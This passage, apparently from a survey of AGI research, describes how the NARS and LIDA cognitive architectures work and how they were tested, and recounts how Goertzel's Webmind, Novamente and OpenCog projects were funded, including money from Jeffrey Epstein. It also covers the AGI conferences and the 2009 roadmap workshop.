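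A system can legitimately add evidence only if it hasn't already counted it. NARS gives every input sentence a serial number, and each conclusion carries a list of the numbers of the inputs behind it. If two beliefs have a number in common, NARS won't combine them. But the lists have a maximum length, and NARS drops the numbers that don't fit. Wang concedes that when beliefs derive from many inputs, the system may therefore miss an overlap and count the same evidence twice. He regards this as undesirable but inevitable with limited memory.

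The rules also leave out the base rates that OpenCog's logic, PLN, uses. In the hidden-ball example, PLN gave the shed a 75% chance, partly because it used the share of all objects that were in the shed. NARS's deduction rule gives a frequency of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, with a confidence of about 0.68. If Maya is avoiding the shed because of spiders, 0.72 is as wrong as 0.75 was. But because the confidence is moderate, direct experience soon outweighs the inference. If the dog finds the next five toys somewhere else, and each counts as one piece of negative evidence, the frequency falls to about 0.22.

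*PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities* (2024) compares the two logics and points out that the NARS rule $f = f_1$, which copies the frequency of one premise into the conclusion, differs drastically from anything in Bayesian statistics. A statistician would want to know how typical mugs are of crockery before generalizing from them. NARS leaves this information out because it would often require prior probabilities that the system has no grounds for. As the paper's title indicates, the omission often makes little difference when the base rates are very uncertain. It probably hurts NARS most when good statistics are available, since the system's basic rules don't use them.

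The example of mugs and cupboards needs only the lowest level of the logic. *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a programming language for NARS agents, lists nine levels. The middle levels add sets, relations, if-then statements and variables. Levels 7 and 8 add time, actions and goals, and level 9 covers self-monitoring. Truth values rest on evidence at every level, so "if the door is closed and I pull the handle, the door opens" has a frequency and a confidence, just as "mugs are crockery" does. NARS learns that rule through induction and revision, and uses it to plan by working backwards from the goal.

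### Priority and forgetting

These rules could generate conclusions forever, but the robot has to act now. NARS groups its beliefs and tasks by the terms they contain, so everything about mugs is in one group, which Wang calls a concept. A task is a new piece of knowledge to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. In each step, the system picks a concept, then a task and a belief within it, and applies whatever rules fit. Its choices depend on priority values, which it keeps adjusting based on what has been useful and what the current situation requires.

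Suppose someone asks the robot whether espresso cups belong in the cupboard. It has no direct answer, but it believes that crockery belongs there, so it derives the question of whether espresso cups are crockery. Induction from another belief may already have produced a "yes" with a confidence of 0.45. If the person wants an answer immediately, the robot gives that one. If it has another second, it may find that espresso cups are crockery, deduce a "yes" with a confidence of 0.81 and switch to this better-supported answer. The robot spends no fixed amount of time on a question and treats no answer as final. Whenever someone needs an answer, it gives the best one it has, if it has one.

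Storage is also limited, so NARS eventually discards low-priority items. OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version of NARS for robots and other real-time uses, puts new events and conclusions in a fixed-size queue, where higher-priority items displace lower-priority ones. ONA never processes most of these events and conclusions. It also selects items strictly by priority, whereas the traditional design draws them from a "bag" partly at random.

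Wang handles the combinatorial explosion by accepting that NARS will never examine most of the possible chains of inference, whereas Goertzel hoped that several algorithms in CogPrime would together cut the search down to a manageable size. Wang's approach keeps NARS responsive but doesn't ensure good answers. If the priorities are poor, the robot may forget a belief it needs, or keep working on vases while the kettle boils over. The quality of the answers depends heavily on the control mechanism. Wang wrote in 2025 that current development was focused on this mechanism and the channels for input and output.

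### Tests against Q-learning

The clearest comparison with another method is in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* (Hammer, 2022). Patrick Hammer, who develops ONA, tested it against Q-learning, a standard method from 1989 that learns from rewards. His version of Q-learning keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. Both programs played simplified versions of the video games Space Invaders and Pong and controlled a simulated robot that collects food in a grid. Each program had ten runs of 10,000 steps per task.

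In rough outline, ONA learned Pong by first moving the bat at random. After it moved the bat left while the ball was on the left and got a hit, it used induction to form the rule "if the ball is on the left and I move left, I hit it". Each later success added positive evidence for the rule, with less weight if the hit came long after the move. Every time ONA tried the rule, it also added a little negative evidence, which a success would outweigh. It then chose the action most likely to achieve the goal, if the expected success was above a set threshold. If no action met the threshold, it took the conditions of its rules as subgoals.

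| Task and measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, share of shots that hit | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong, share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without a "stop" action, share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grid robot, food collected | 91 | 87 |

The only large gap is in the first version of Pong. There the bat keeps moving until the player stops it, so what happens next depends on an earlier action as well as on the latest one. Hammer attributes the gap to this, because Q-learning assumes that the current state and action are enough to predict the outcome. When he removed the stop action, the gap nearly vanished. (For the grid robot, his text suggests a slight lead for Q-learning at the end, which is hard to reconcile with the 91 and 87 in his results.)

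This is decent evidence that a logic can learn simple skills from rewards about as well as a basic learning algorithm can, but weaker evidence that ONA is better. A Q-learner that also received the bat's direction of movement would probably have handled the stop action. Hammer's settings also gave a reward one step away only a tenth of the weight of an immediate one, which may have hurt the Q-learner in a game where the benefit of stopping comes later. Both programs received ready-made symbols, such as "enemy left" or "ball right", rather than the screen image. An earlier study compared ONA with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network in place of the table, on balancing a pole, but Hammer considers the results weaker because the two systems received different inputs.

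### Tests borrowed from animal psychology

*From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding* (Johansson and Hammer, 2026) reviews four studies that tested ONA on the kinds of tasks psychologists give to animals and children. In the first, published in 2024 as *Machine Psychology*, ONA saw coloured lights and had to learn which choice earned a reward. Its accuracy reached 100%, fell when the experimenters reversed the rule, and then recovered. Another study trained ONA to match green with green and blue with blue, then tested it on red and yellow. It matched the new colours correctly every time because it had formed a rule with a variable in place of the colour.

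The most demanding study tested ONA on the relations "same" and "opposite". If A is the opposite of B, and B is the opposite of C, then A is the same as C. After training on how the two relations combine, ONA learned some relations among new symbols and then had to derive others it had never practised. It scored 100%, compared with 50% for guessing.

ONA needed few examples. In a sample trial from *Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system*, it formed a rule after one rewarded choice, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.19, equivalent to about a quarter of a piece of evidence. But the tasks were tiny. The colour and light experiments used about four stimuli or fewer, again as ready-made symbols. For "same" and "opposite", the researchers also had to add a mechanism for "acquired relations", which Johansson and Hammer say is not an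 inherent part of NARS. A perfect score therefore shows that the system can learn such relations from feedback when people supply the symbols and the added mechanism.

### Joining NARS to language models

NARS has usually needed its input in Narsese, which hardly anyone writes. In a draft paper on natural language, Wang planned for NARS to learn language through its general reasoning mechanism, as it learns anything else, without a separate language module. *NARS GPT*, one of the recent projects to take a shortcut, is an open-source program that uses a GPT language model to turn English into statements for ONA, which stores them long-term and does the reasoning. When NARS GPT answers a question, it can cite the memories that support the answer and give its confidence in that answer.

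Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, built 1,000 English reasoning problems to help train and test such combinations. In one problem, Jasiah values creativity and loves drawings, and anyone who does both is artistic. The question is whether Jasiah is not innovative. The right answer is "uncertain", since nothing connects being artistic with being innovative. The hardest problems take six to nine inference steps. A compiler translates a standard-logic version of each problem into Narsese, and ONA runs for 20 cycles before it receives the question.

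Gabriel and Wang kept only the problems that ONA got right, so this isn't a test of how well ONA reasons. They don't report how many problems they discarded, and they give no accuracy figures for any language model. They also score a missing answer as "uncertain", so ONA could get some of the problems they kept right by failing to find anything. They acknowledge that the compiler handles only part of standard logic and sometimes makes a statement stronger than the original. For example, it turns "if A, then B or C" into two rules, "if A, then B" and "if A, then C".

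In *PCRLLM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models to do the reasoning themselves and to write out each step in a form that a program could check against Wang's logic. The models were small versions of Qwen with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 examples. On 100 two-step test problems, larger models did better, but in many settings fewer than 20% of the answers were valid, even with fairly lenient marking. The experiment shows that small language models don't easily learn Wang's truth functions from so few examples, but we can't infer much from it about what a leading language model could do.

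### Objections and replies

Perception is the most obvious gap, because ONA can't use raw numbers or images unless another program first turns them into symbols. For robots, Hammer proposes using YOLOv4, a neural network that detects objects. *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022) likewise describes a system in which NARS receives each vehicle's type, position, speed and direction and issues alerts. Many years after Wang began the project, *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021) applied OpenNARS, the main open-source version, to a real-time visual task and claimed to be the first to do so.

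Wang replies that NARS can use other techniques as plug-in tools. This is reasonable as engineering, but it fits awkwardly with his claim that a single reasoning process handles perception, learning and planning. If a neural network identifies mugs, much of the perception happens before NARS starts reasoning, and NARS can't easily correct the network if it confuses mugs with vases.

A related objection is that NARS needs simple concepts before it can form compound ones. Wang holds that a concept summarizes a pattern in the system's experience, and that its meaning consists of its relations to other concepts. *A General Theory of Intelligence* explains how new concepts form. When NARS meets something that is both green and a light, it can create the compound "green light". It builds only combinations it has met an instance of, and useful ones gain evidence while the rest fade. This is a sensible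 answer for compounds, but in the experiments with ONA, "green" and "light" themselves came from the people who encoded the input.

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), a paper on a rival design, objects that NARS treats time as peripheral, introducing it only at level 7 of its logic, which makes real-time control difficult. ONA partly addresses this. It has separate mechanisms for temporal and procedural inference, and Johansson and Hammer report that it has controlled a robot that coped when a bottle tipped over or somebody moved it. Wang's course notes, *NARS as an AGI*, claim that NARS avoids the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying everything that an action does and doesn't change, because it never tries to give a complete list.

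Other critics doubt that logic is the right model for a mind, arguing that people reason badly and brains don't contain formulas. Wang answers that a conclusion can be logical when a person draws it and still look like a mistake after later experience. He adds that NARS models how any intelligent system should reason and needn't reproduce the details of the human brain.

The objection about scale is harder to answer, because the experiments with lights, colours and simple games barely test whether NARS can find the relevant beliefs in time when it has millions of them. Wang is right that any real system needs limits on memory and on the work done in each step, and these limits allow NARS to keep running however much it knows. But a robot with four beliefs about lights will find the relevant one almost whatever its priorities are, while a robot with ten million beliefs depends almost entirely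 on its priorities to find the right few in time.

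## How does LIDA's cognitive cycle work?

LIDA also has to find the few items that matter among many, which it does through a competition for consciousness, a mechanism from psychology. In *LIDA* (2014), Franklin, Madl and colleagues present attention as a way to cope with the combinatorial explosion of memories, perceptions and possible actions.

### Global workspace theory

The mechanism comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in 1988. He proposed that the mind consists of many specialized processes that run in parallel, mostly unconsciously, and compete for a shared workspace that holds very little at a time. The workspace broadcasts the winner's content to all the other processes, and this content is what the person is conscious of at that moment. *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) compares this arrangement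 to a theatre, where a spotlight lights one spot on the stage and an audience of experts watches from the dark. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) contrasts it with a "pairwise" design, in which modules communicate directly with one another. Twenty modules would need 190 direct connections, but only 20 connections to a workspace.

LIDA's designers call content "conscious" if the system broadcasts it and uses it to act and learn. They use the word in a functional sense and don't claim that the program experiences anything.

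### One stimulus through a full cycle

Suppose the kitchen robot is looking for a mug when the kettle starts to boil over. The steps of the cycle follow *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial* (Franklin, Madl and colleagues, 2016).

The cycle begins with understanding. Sensory Memory holds the raw sound and image for tens of milliseconds, while simple detectors pick out features such as a hiss and a cloud of steam. The detectors activate nodes in Perceptual Associative Memory, the memory for recognizing things. If the node for "boiling kettle" becomes active enough, a copy enters the Workspace, where the robot keeps a model of its current situation.

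The copy then cues other memories. Spatial Memory supplies the position of the hob. Transient Episodic Memory, which keeps events for a few hours or a day, supplies the fact that the robot filled the kettle to the brim this morning. Declarative Memory, which keeps older events and general facts, supplies the fact that boiling water scalds. Meanwhile, "codelets", small pieces of code that each do one job when a particular kind of condition is met, add relationships between these items. One codelet might check the Conscious Contents Queue, a record of roughly the last three seconds of broadcasts, find that the robot has just turned up the heat, and link the two events as cause and effect.

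By now the Workspace contains more than the robot can act on. In the attention phase, another set of codelets scans it. One is searching for mugs, the robot's goal, and has found a handle on the draining board. Another responds to sudden loud noises and has found the kettle. Each codelet puts what it has found into a "coalition" and gives the coalition an activation, a number that depends mainly on how active the content already is, how well it matches what the codelet looks for and how often that codelet has won before. If the mug coalition gets 0.5 and the kettle coalition 0.8, the kettle coalition wins, and the Global Workspace broadcasts its content to almost every module.

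The competition starts when one coalition, or all of them together, passes a threshold, or when too much time has gone by without a new coalition or a broadcast. A robot in a silent kitchen would therefore still have conscious contents, though not very important ones.

The last phase is action and learning. Procedural Memory compares the broadcast with its schemes, each with a context, an action and an expected result. The schemes for switching off the hob and lifting the kettle both match, and Action Selection chooses one. Sensory Motor Memory turns the choice into motor commands. A new codelet then watches for the expected result. If the hissing stops and this information wins a later competition, the scheme for switching off the hob becomes stronger.

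Madl and colleagues write that consciousness "solves the relevancy problem", because the broadcast reaches every module and those that can contribute respond. This seems to solve only part of the problem. The competition compares numbers, so the robot deals with the kettle first only if its codelets have given the kettle the higher number. LIDA adjusts these numbers with experience, much as NARS adjusts its priorities, and in both systems it is unclear what happens when the memories become very large.

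### How long does a cycle take?

Madl and colleagues proposed how long each phase takes in people. Perception takes 80–100 milliseconds, the conscious broadcast starts 200–280 milliseconds after the stimulus, and action selection takes 60–110 milliseconds from the start of the broadcast. A whole cycle would therefore take 260–390 milliseconds.

The figures come from other researchers' brain experiments. Part of the evidence for the timing of perception is that magnetic pulses to the visual system impair sight most at 80–100 milliseconds after the stimulus and hardly at all later. To time the broadcast, the authors looked for the moment when activity spreads beyond the sensory areas, for instance when people consciously see a word they could have missed. They often had to calculate the time for action selection by subtracting the other stages from the total reaction time. In one experiment,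 people reacted after 279 milliseconds on average, and the activity that the authors associate with the broadcast began at 200 milliseconds. Allowing another 20 milliseconds for the signal to reach the hand leaves about 60 for choosing the action.

This subtraction assumes that people start choosing an action only after the broadcast. That order is part of LIDA's hypothesis, so the result isn't independent evidence for the hypothesis. The experiments also used very simple stimuli and mostly required no recall, so the robot's kettle example, which involves several memories, would probably take longer.

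A new cycle can start before the last one has finished, but broadcasts have to happen one at a time. The tutorial cites the 2011 paper for a rate of about ten cycles a second. But that paper ties broadcasts to a brain rhythm of four to seven a second, and each cycle has one broadcast, so the two figures don't fit together well.

Madl and colleagues then built two simulated agents. The first watched a light and pressed a button when it turned green. It took an average of 283 milliseconds over 30 trials, compared with the figure of about 200 they inferred for adults from published reaction times. They attribute most of the gap to anticipation, since people get ready to press before the light changes and the agent couldn't. The rough agreement is weak evidence for the model, because they had tuned the agent to human data. For example, its attention codelets ran every 200 milliseconds because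 that is when conscious processing seems to begin in people.

The second agent repeated a 1968 experiment by the psychologist Alan Allport, which was a more serious challenge to LIDA. Twelve people watched a line step upwards through 12 positions on a screen. When it moved fast enough, they saw 12 motionless lines. In one version, the screen then stayed blank for as long as the line had taken to climb. If consciousness consisted of separate frames, like a film, the movement should disappear at two speeds, one twice the other. The lines and the blank would fit into a single frame at the higher speed, while frames with all the lines would alternate with empty ones at the lower speed. People who started slow and sped up should therefore stop at a different speed from people who started fast and slowed down.

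They didn't, or at least not by close to a factor of two. The table gives the display's full cycle time, in milliseconds, at which the movement disappeared.

| Display | People, speeding up | People, slowing down | LIDA agent, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With blank period | 95.5 | 81.4 | 96 |
| Without blank period | 86.2 | 70.7 | 84 |

LIDA's broadcasts are also separate events, but recent content can persist from one to the next, which lets the agent avoid the false prediction. The agent doesn't reproduce the smaller difference of about 15 milliseconds between the two human averages, which the paper treats as insignificant. The rival theory, that consciousness is continuous, also predicts a single threshold, so the experiment is consistent with LIDA's account but doesn't favour it over the rival.

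Later agents simulated other findings about attention. People who look for two letters in a rapid stream of digits often miss the second letter if it comes soon after the first with a digit in between. One agent reproduced this "attentional blink" once its designers assumed that attention draws on a resource that takes about 400 milliseconds to recharge. Another agent took 360 milliseconds to respond to a target when a cue had appeared on the same side of the screen and 380 milliseconds when the cue had appeared on the other side, which is similar to the human results.

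Madl and colleagues set a much stricter standard for the future, which is to reproduce many different experiments with a single set of parameters. Meeting it would be good evidence for the model, because a designer could no longer tune each agent to its own experiment. The tutorial describes more agents but doesn't report a set of parameters that meets this standard.

### What LIDA added to IDA

LIDA grew out of IDA, the Intelligent Distribution Agent, which Franklin's group developed for the US Navy. "Distribution" is the Navy's term for giving sailors new jobs at the end of a tour of duty. Franklin's group built IDA to automate the work of detailers, the Navy employees who negotiate these jobs with sailors by phone and email. IDA read emails in ordinary English, looked up the sailor's record and the vacancies in Navy databases, and weighed the Navy's needs and policies against the sailor's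 preferences. It then offered jobs by email and negotiated over them.

Franklin and colleagues report that the Navy tested and accepted IDA, and that a commercial software firm got the job of adapting it for the web. They don't report how often IDA's offers were suitable or how it compared with a human detailer, so the Navy's acceptance is the main evidence that it worked well.

IDA ran on a slightly simplified version of LIDA's cycle, but its programmers wrote all of it by hand and it learned nothing. It was narrow AI by the AGI community's definition. Its success shows that a program with this kind of cycle can do a useful office job, though that success may be due largely to the hand-written knowledge about Navy jobs.

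The "L" in LIDA stands for learning. *MIRA* (2019), which describes a film recommender that outside researchers built on LIDA, lists three kinds that Franklin added: perceptual learning of objects and categories, episodic learning of events, and procedural learning of actions. His group later added others, including learning what to pay attention to. All of these happen after the broadcast. Once the kettle wins, each memory can store something new about it or strengthen what it already has. LIDA learns at every opportunity, but most of what it stores soon fades unless it comes to consciousness again. Franklin and colleagues call this Darwinian because each cycle produces many candidates and only the useful ones last.

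LIDA's developers also make the stronger claim that, in people, consciousness is both necessary and sufficient for significant learning. Implicit learning looks like a counterexample, since people can pick up patterns they can't describe. The developers reply in the tutorial that the learners in such experiments are conscious while they learn. But people can be conscious of a task without being conscious of the pattern in it, and the hypothesis seems to require consciousness of the pattern. An engineer can ignore this dispute, because tying learning to the broadcast may be a good way to limit what a machine stores even if human brains work differently.

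### The model and the software

Franklin and colleagues distinguish between LIDA's conceptual model, which describes how minds work in general, and its computational model, which is the software. Their descriptions of the software varied. Franklin, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2007) presented LIDA as "a working model of" machine consciousness. The 2011 timing paper calls the software framework "almost completely implemented" in one place and "partially implemented" in another. In 2016 the tutorial gave a list of 20 modules and mechanisms, with the status of each in the group's general framework, which is written in Java:

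| Status | Modules and mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Full (7) | Workspace, Conscious Contents Queue, Global Workspace, Transient Episodic Memory, Declarative Memory, Procedural Memory, Action Selection |
| Partial (7) | Sensory Memory, Perceptual Associative Memory, structure-building codelets, attention codelets, Sensory Motor Memory, execution of motor plans, learning |
| None (6) | Spatial Memory, interface to a robot, emotions, alarms (emergency reactions that bypass consciousness), deliberate decisions, moral decisions |

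Individual agents had partial versions of spatial memory, the robot interface and moral decisions. So the middle of the cycle existed as code, but perception, movement and learning were far too incomplete for the software to handle a real kettle. The simulated experiments needed little more than what existed. The agent with the light required no image processing, and only one action ever applied at a time, so it never had to choose between actions.

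Deliberate decisions are probably the most important gap. In the conceptual model, a thirsty agent might become conscious of the option of having a beer, which starts a timer. If the agent becomes conscious of the objection that it is too early for a beer, the timer stops, and a counterargument can restart it. If the time runs out, the option becomes a goal. This takes many cycles, but much of the group's earlier work concerned processes within a single cycle. One exception, a program called Medical Agent X for diagnosing illnesses over many cycles, was still under development in 2016. The group therefore had little evidence that its cycles would combine into reasoning or planning.

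The software also had a basic technical problem because it stored knowledge as networks of nodes and links. It constantly had to compare these networks, and each comparison could take a lot of computation. Neural networks were hard to connect to the software because they produce lists of numbers instead. The group was working on a replacement, Vector LIDA, that would use such lists throughout.

### LIDA as a foundation for AGI

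Franklin argued for LIDA as a basis for AGI in his chapter for the 2007 Bethesda volume. He described the model as an attempt at a cognitive "theory of everything", covering perception, several memories, attention, action, learning, deliberation and solving unfamiliar problems. Other researchers could build on the architecture and use its vocabulary to discuss and compare their own designs. Faghihi and Franklin argued for it again in *The LIDA Model as a Foundational Architecture for AGI* (2012). Franklin, Strain and colleagues (2014) then invited AGI researchers to discuss which of LIDA's basic hypotheses an AGI would need.

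The argument's strength is its coverage of the functions an agent needs. A researcher who starts from LIDA is unlikely to overlook, for example, memory for recent events, such as where the agent parked that morning. But listing functions doesn't provide the mechanisms to perform them, and the parts that would make a system general, such as open-ended learning and multi-step reasoning, were the least implemented. The case for a shared vocabulary is stronger because it doesn't depend on the software.

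Franklin died in January 2023. As of March 2026, the newest entries on the University of Memphis group's *Papers* list were three from 2023. Two are by Daqi Dong and are about an agent that describes its own conscious contents. The third, which Franklin co-authored, models the self. The list may be out of date, but it suggests that the group's own work has slowed a great deal or stopped.

Other researchers have used LIDA's ideas, mostly without its software. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) bases its model of human skill partly on the cycle. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) lists several designs that apply global workspace theory or related ideas to agents built on language models, including a 2023 LIDA-inspired proposal by Romero and colleagues. The paper borrows the pattern of parallel processes, competition and broadcast for health monitoring,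 as an engineering technique rather than a theory of mind.

*"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) comes closer to a full cycle. Its agent takes in a new input, retrieves related memories, generates several candidate thoughts, criticizes them and selects a winner. It also measures how varied its recent thoughts have been, written $H$, and sets the randomness of the next ones to

$$T = T_{\text{base}} + \alpha e^{-\beta H},$$

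where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. When the agent repeats itself, $H$ falls and $T$ rises, which pushes it towards something new. LIDA selects the coalition with the highest activation, whereas this agent has a separate component that judges the candidates and the criticisms of them.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026), which cites LIDA, proposes a causal test of whether a trained language model performs global-workspace computation. Franklin's group designed LIDA's workspace and then built modules around it, but a test like this could detect a workspace that nobody designed.

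## Who paid for the work, and what did its conferences do?

The US Navy funded Franklin's group to build a program that could find new jobs for sailors, and LIDA grew out of that program. Much of OpenCog's money also came from companies and governments that wanted data analysis, game characters or robots rather than general intelligence, which Goertzel's team worked on alongside those projects.

NARS needed much less money, because it has mostly been the work of one professor and his students. According to Digital Futures' *Scholar in residence Pei Wang* (2022), Wang began developing his model in the mid-1980s, worked for several companies from 1996 to 2001 and has been at Temple University since then. In 2022 he was still an associate professor outside the tenure track. That year he used a sabbatical to spend three months in Stockholm, working closely with Johansson and with Hammer, who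 had a postdoctoral post there. A project this small can survive for decades without a large funder, but few people can work on it at once.

### Webmind and Novamente

For a few years in the late 1990s, investors paid directly for work on general intelligence. Goertzel and five co-founders started Webmind to build and sell the first truly intelligent computer program. *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), written a week after the company closed, describes how it had stayed in business.

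The first money came in early 1998 from the family of Lisa Pazer, a co-founder and former Wall Street market analyst, and was enough for about three months. The founders planned to use pieces of their unfinished AI engine to predict financial markets from the news, and to live on the sales while they finished the rest. Sales were slow, but a Wall Street Journal column about the company brought in cash from wealthy readers, which lasted about six more months. A friend then made a large last-minute loan, and in early 1999 a small Chicago venture capital firm invested. More than once, money reached the bank only a couple of hours before payroll was due.

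The market soon improved so much that the founders tried to persuade the venture capitalists to invest less than they wanted to. Andy Siciliano, who had run the foreign exchange group at the bank UBS, offered to become chief executive and invest a substantial sum of his own. The company also hired Wang, and Goertzel's team built many aspects of his half-finished thinking machine into theirs.

Goertzel thought that few early investors understood the project. One partner at the Chicago firm sold it to others as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", since it would either make them rich or at least give them a good story. The investment is therefore poor evidence that experts had examined and believed in the design. When technology shares crashed, investors of this kind became scarce, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. The company had search software running on public websites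 and corporate networks, according to a notice by Webmind Inc., but its AI engine was incomplete.

Goertzel's next system, Novamente, began that year as a spare-time project. A consulting business used parts of it in work for customers including the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and INSCOM, the US Army's intelligence command. These customers wanted fairly simple tools for finding patterns in data or analysing language. Goertzel (2007) reported that none of them had wanted to fund the long and difficult job of building a system that could understand itself, and that he had only recently been able to put three people on that job full-time.

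Contract work kept some of the software in use and tested parts of it on real data. But customers paid for parts that were useful on their own, so this work could go on for years without anyone learning whether cognitive synergy worked.

### Hong Kong, Epstein and SingularityNET

In the 2010s Goertzel was based in Hong Kong, where he was chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, the maker of the humanoid robot Sophia. The Hong Kong government became an important funder of OpenCog through grants for research at the city's Polytechnic University. It too paid for applications. A funding proposal from late 2013 describes separate grants for a toolkit to control characters in commercial games, for controlling Hanson's small Robokind robots during 2014 and 2015, and for a smartphone program that could talk about films, music and other media.

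NDTV Profit's *Epstein Connection* explains that a project could receive this public money only if an industry sponsor covered 10% of its costs. The government paid the other 90%.

Some of the sponsor's money came from Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who had accepted a plea deal in Florida in 2008 that included a charge involving a minor. For the South China Morning Post investigation *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong*, Mycroft examined nearly 800 pages of files released by the US Justice Department. Epstein provided at least US$113,000 for OpenCog between 2010 and 2015, which helped Goertzel secure at least HK$8.9 million in government grants. Mycroft reports no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

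A report by the news agency EFE in El Comercio, *Salen a la luz vínculos de Jeffrey Epstein*, puts the grants at about US$1.13 million for 2010 to 2016. It adds that Epstein's money went through Humanity+, a non-profit that promotes using technology to enhance human beings, and that Novamente formally sponsored three university projects. At a ratio of nine to one, the sponsor would have paid around US$126,000 towards such grants, so Epstein's contribution could have covered most of the sponsor's share.

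Goertzel gives a higher total. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, he estimates that Epstein gave about $360,000 over roughly seventeen years, beginning with a research fellowship of about $100,000 at the University of New Mexico in 2001. He says he deeply regrets the connection. He writes that about $100,000 of the total came after Epstein's 2008 sentence. However, the amounts he lists for 2009 to 2016 add up to about $260,000, including $50,000 for work on a book, though he isn't sure of that figure.

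Goertzel had asked for far more. *Jeffrey Epstein IV Foundation AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal* (Goertzel, 2013), which was addressed to one of Epstein's foundations and is among the released files, requested US$80 million over eight years for a team of 80 scientists and engineers. Neither Mycroft's minimum nor Goertzel's own list includes anything close to that, so Epstein probably turned it down or ignored it. The proposal adds that moving some of the work to cheaper countries could cut the cost by a factor of 3.4, which would bring it to about $24 million.

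Goertzel later told a local newspaper, the Vashon-Maury Island Beachcomber (*After Epstein*, 2026), that his AI projects had received "many tens of millions of dollars, maybe up to $50 million" over 17 years. If he is right, he raised more in total than the cheaper version of the plan would have cost. But $50 million over 17 years is only about $3 million a year, and it had to pay for many separate projects. He never received a budget like the one in the proposal to spend on CogPrime alone, though this doesn't show that such a budget would have changed the outcome.

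In 2017 Goertzel founded SingularityNET, a blockchain-based platform for AI programs, which raised money by selling its own digital token. This gave him funding that didn't depend on grant committees or consulting clients. But token buyers, like Webmind's investors, didn't have to judge whether a cognitive architecture worked. In early 2026 Goertzel was still chief executive of SingularityNET, and NDTV Profit says he also leads the OpenCog Foundation and the AGI Society, which organises the field's annual conference.

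### A conference of their own

People from all three projects helped create the field's institutions. After the 2006 Bethesda workshop, the first annual conference, AGI-08, was held in Memphis, where Franklin taught. Wang became vice chair of the AGI Society and the founding chief executive editor of its *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. Later conferences were held in other places where members worked. For example, Wang and his Stockholm colleagues planned the 2023 meeting for Digital Futures, the research centre he had visited.

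AGI-19's *Schedule* (2019) gives a good idea of what happened at one of these meetings. The first day consisted of tutorials on NARS and OpenCog, then parallel workshops in which people could work with either system. Over the next two days there were 16 contributed talks, besides keynotes and posters:

| Session topic | Talks |
|---|---|
| Architectures (two sessions) | 5 |
| Machine learning | 4 |
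| Symbolic pattern mining | 3 |
| Applications | 2 |
| Ethics and philosophy | 2 |

Machine learning therefore had four of the 16 talks, or five if we include one from the applications session about agents that learn from rewards. We can't tell from one year's figures whether this share was rising. But the community still gave more of its programme to architectures than to machine learning, seven years after the date Wang gives for the start of deep learning's rapid progress.

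OpenCog and NARS also supplied nearly a third of the talks. All three talks on pattern mining had Goertzel or OpenCog developers among their authors, and two others came from Hammer and from Wang's group. No contributed talk had LIDA in its title. A few long-running projects would have been very visible to a newcomer, partly because they offered the tutorials.

The last day, called the "Future of AI Event", opened with a keynote by Goertzel and included a SingularityNET announcement and panels on deep learning, AGI in China and applications. The meeting therefore served both as a research conference and as a place to promote companies. Some of the series' funding also came from private donors. Goertzel's list of Epstein's contributions includes $10,000 in 2009 to sponsor an AGI conference.

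The community also overlapped with futurist groups, especially through the Singularity Summits, public conferences about the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people and change the world faster than anyone can foresee. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the effects of such machines, ran the summits. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal about technology and society, watched Goertzel speak at that year's summit. Goertzel showed a virtual dog, explained cognitive synergy and described AI programs that had found useful results in scientific data. He finished by telling the audience that the way to bring about the singularity was to provide money and C++ programmers.

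The blogger was unimpressed, and one of the complaints has some merit. Programs that find patterns in scientific data were not new by 2009, and success of that kind had drawn AI researchers away from general intelligence decades earlier. It's odd for an AGI researcher to present such narrow successes as steps towards AGI.

Futurist groups gave Goertzel an audience that already took human-level AI seriously, at a time when his clients didn't want to pay for it. They were a reasonable place to look for support, since few other people were listening. His 2007 remarks about those clients appeared in a journal of the Terasem movement, whose members hope to copy human minds into computers. He also suggested there that a simulated world could hold both baby AIs and partial human "uploads". A mainstream AI researcher who looked up the field would have found its technical arguments mixed with claims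 like these, which can't have helped it win grants.

### The roadmap workshop

A workshop at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville in October 2009 produced the community's most careful attempt to say what progress would look like. John Laird and Pat Langley had already organised two meetings, in Ann Arbor and Tempe, on how to evaluate human-level AI, and Itamar Arel had given a talk about a possible roadmap at that year's AGI conference. Twelve participants and collaborators, including Goertzel, published the workshop's results in *AI Magazine* in 2012.

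In that article, Adams and colleagues first adopted Nilsson's goal of a machine that could learn any human job, then had to choose a starting point. Projects began from very different places, so they used human development from birth to adulthood as a common scale. One axis of their map shows Jean Piaget's stages of individual development, from an infant's movements to an adolescent's abstract reasoning. The other, based on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's work, shows growing involvement with other people and with cultural tools such as books.

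They then placed test scenarios on this map. The article speaks of seven scenarios but describes them under six headings, and the numbers agree if its robot and virtual preschools count separately:

| Scenario | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many unfamiliar games using only the picture, the sound and the controls |
| Robot preschool | Play, build and talk in a physical body, with abilities like a young child's |
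| Virtual preschool | Do much the same as a character in a simulated world |
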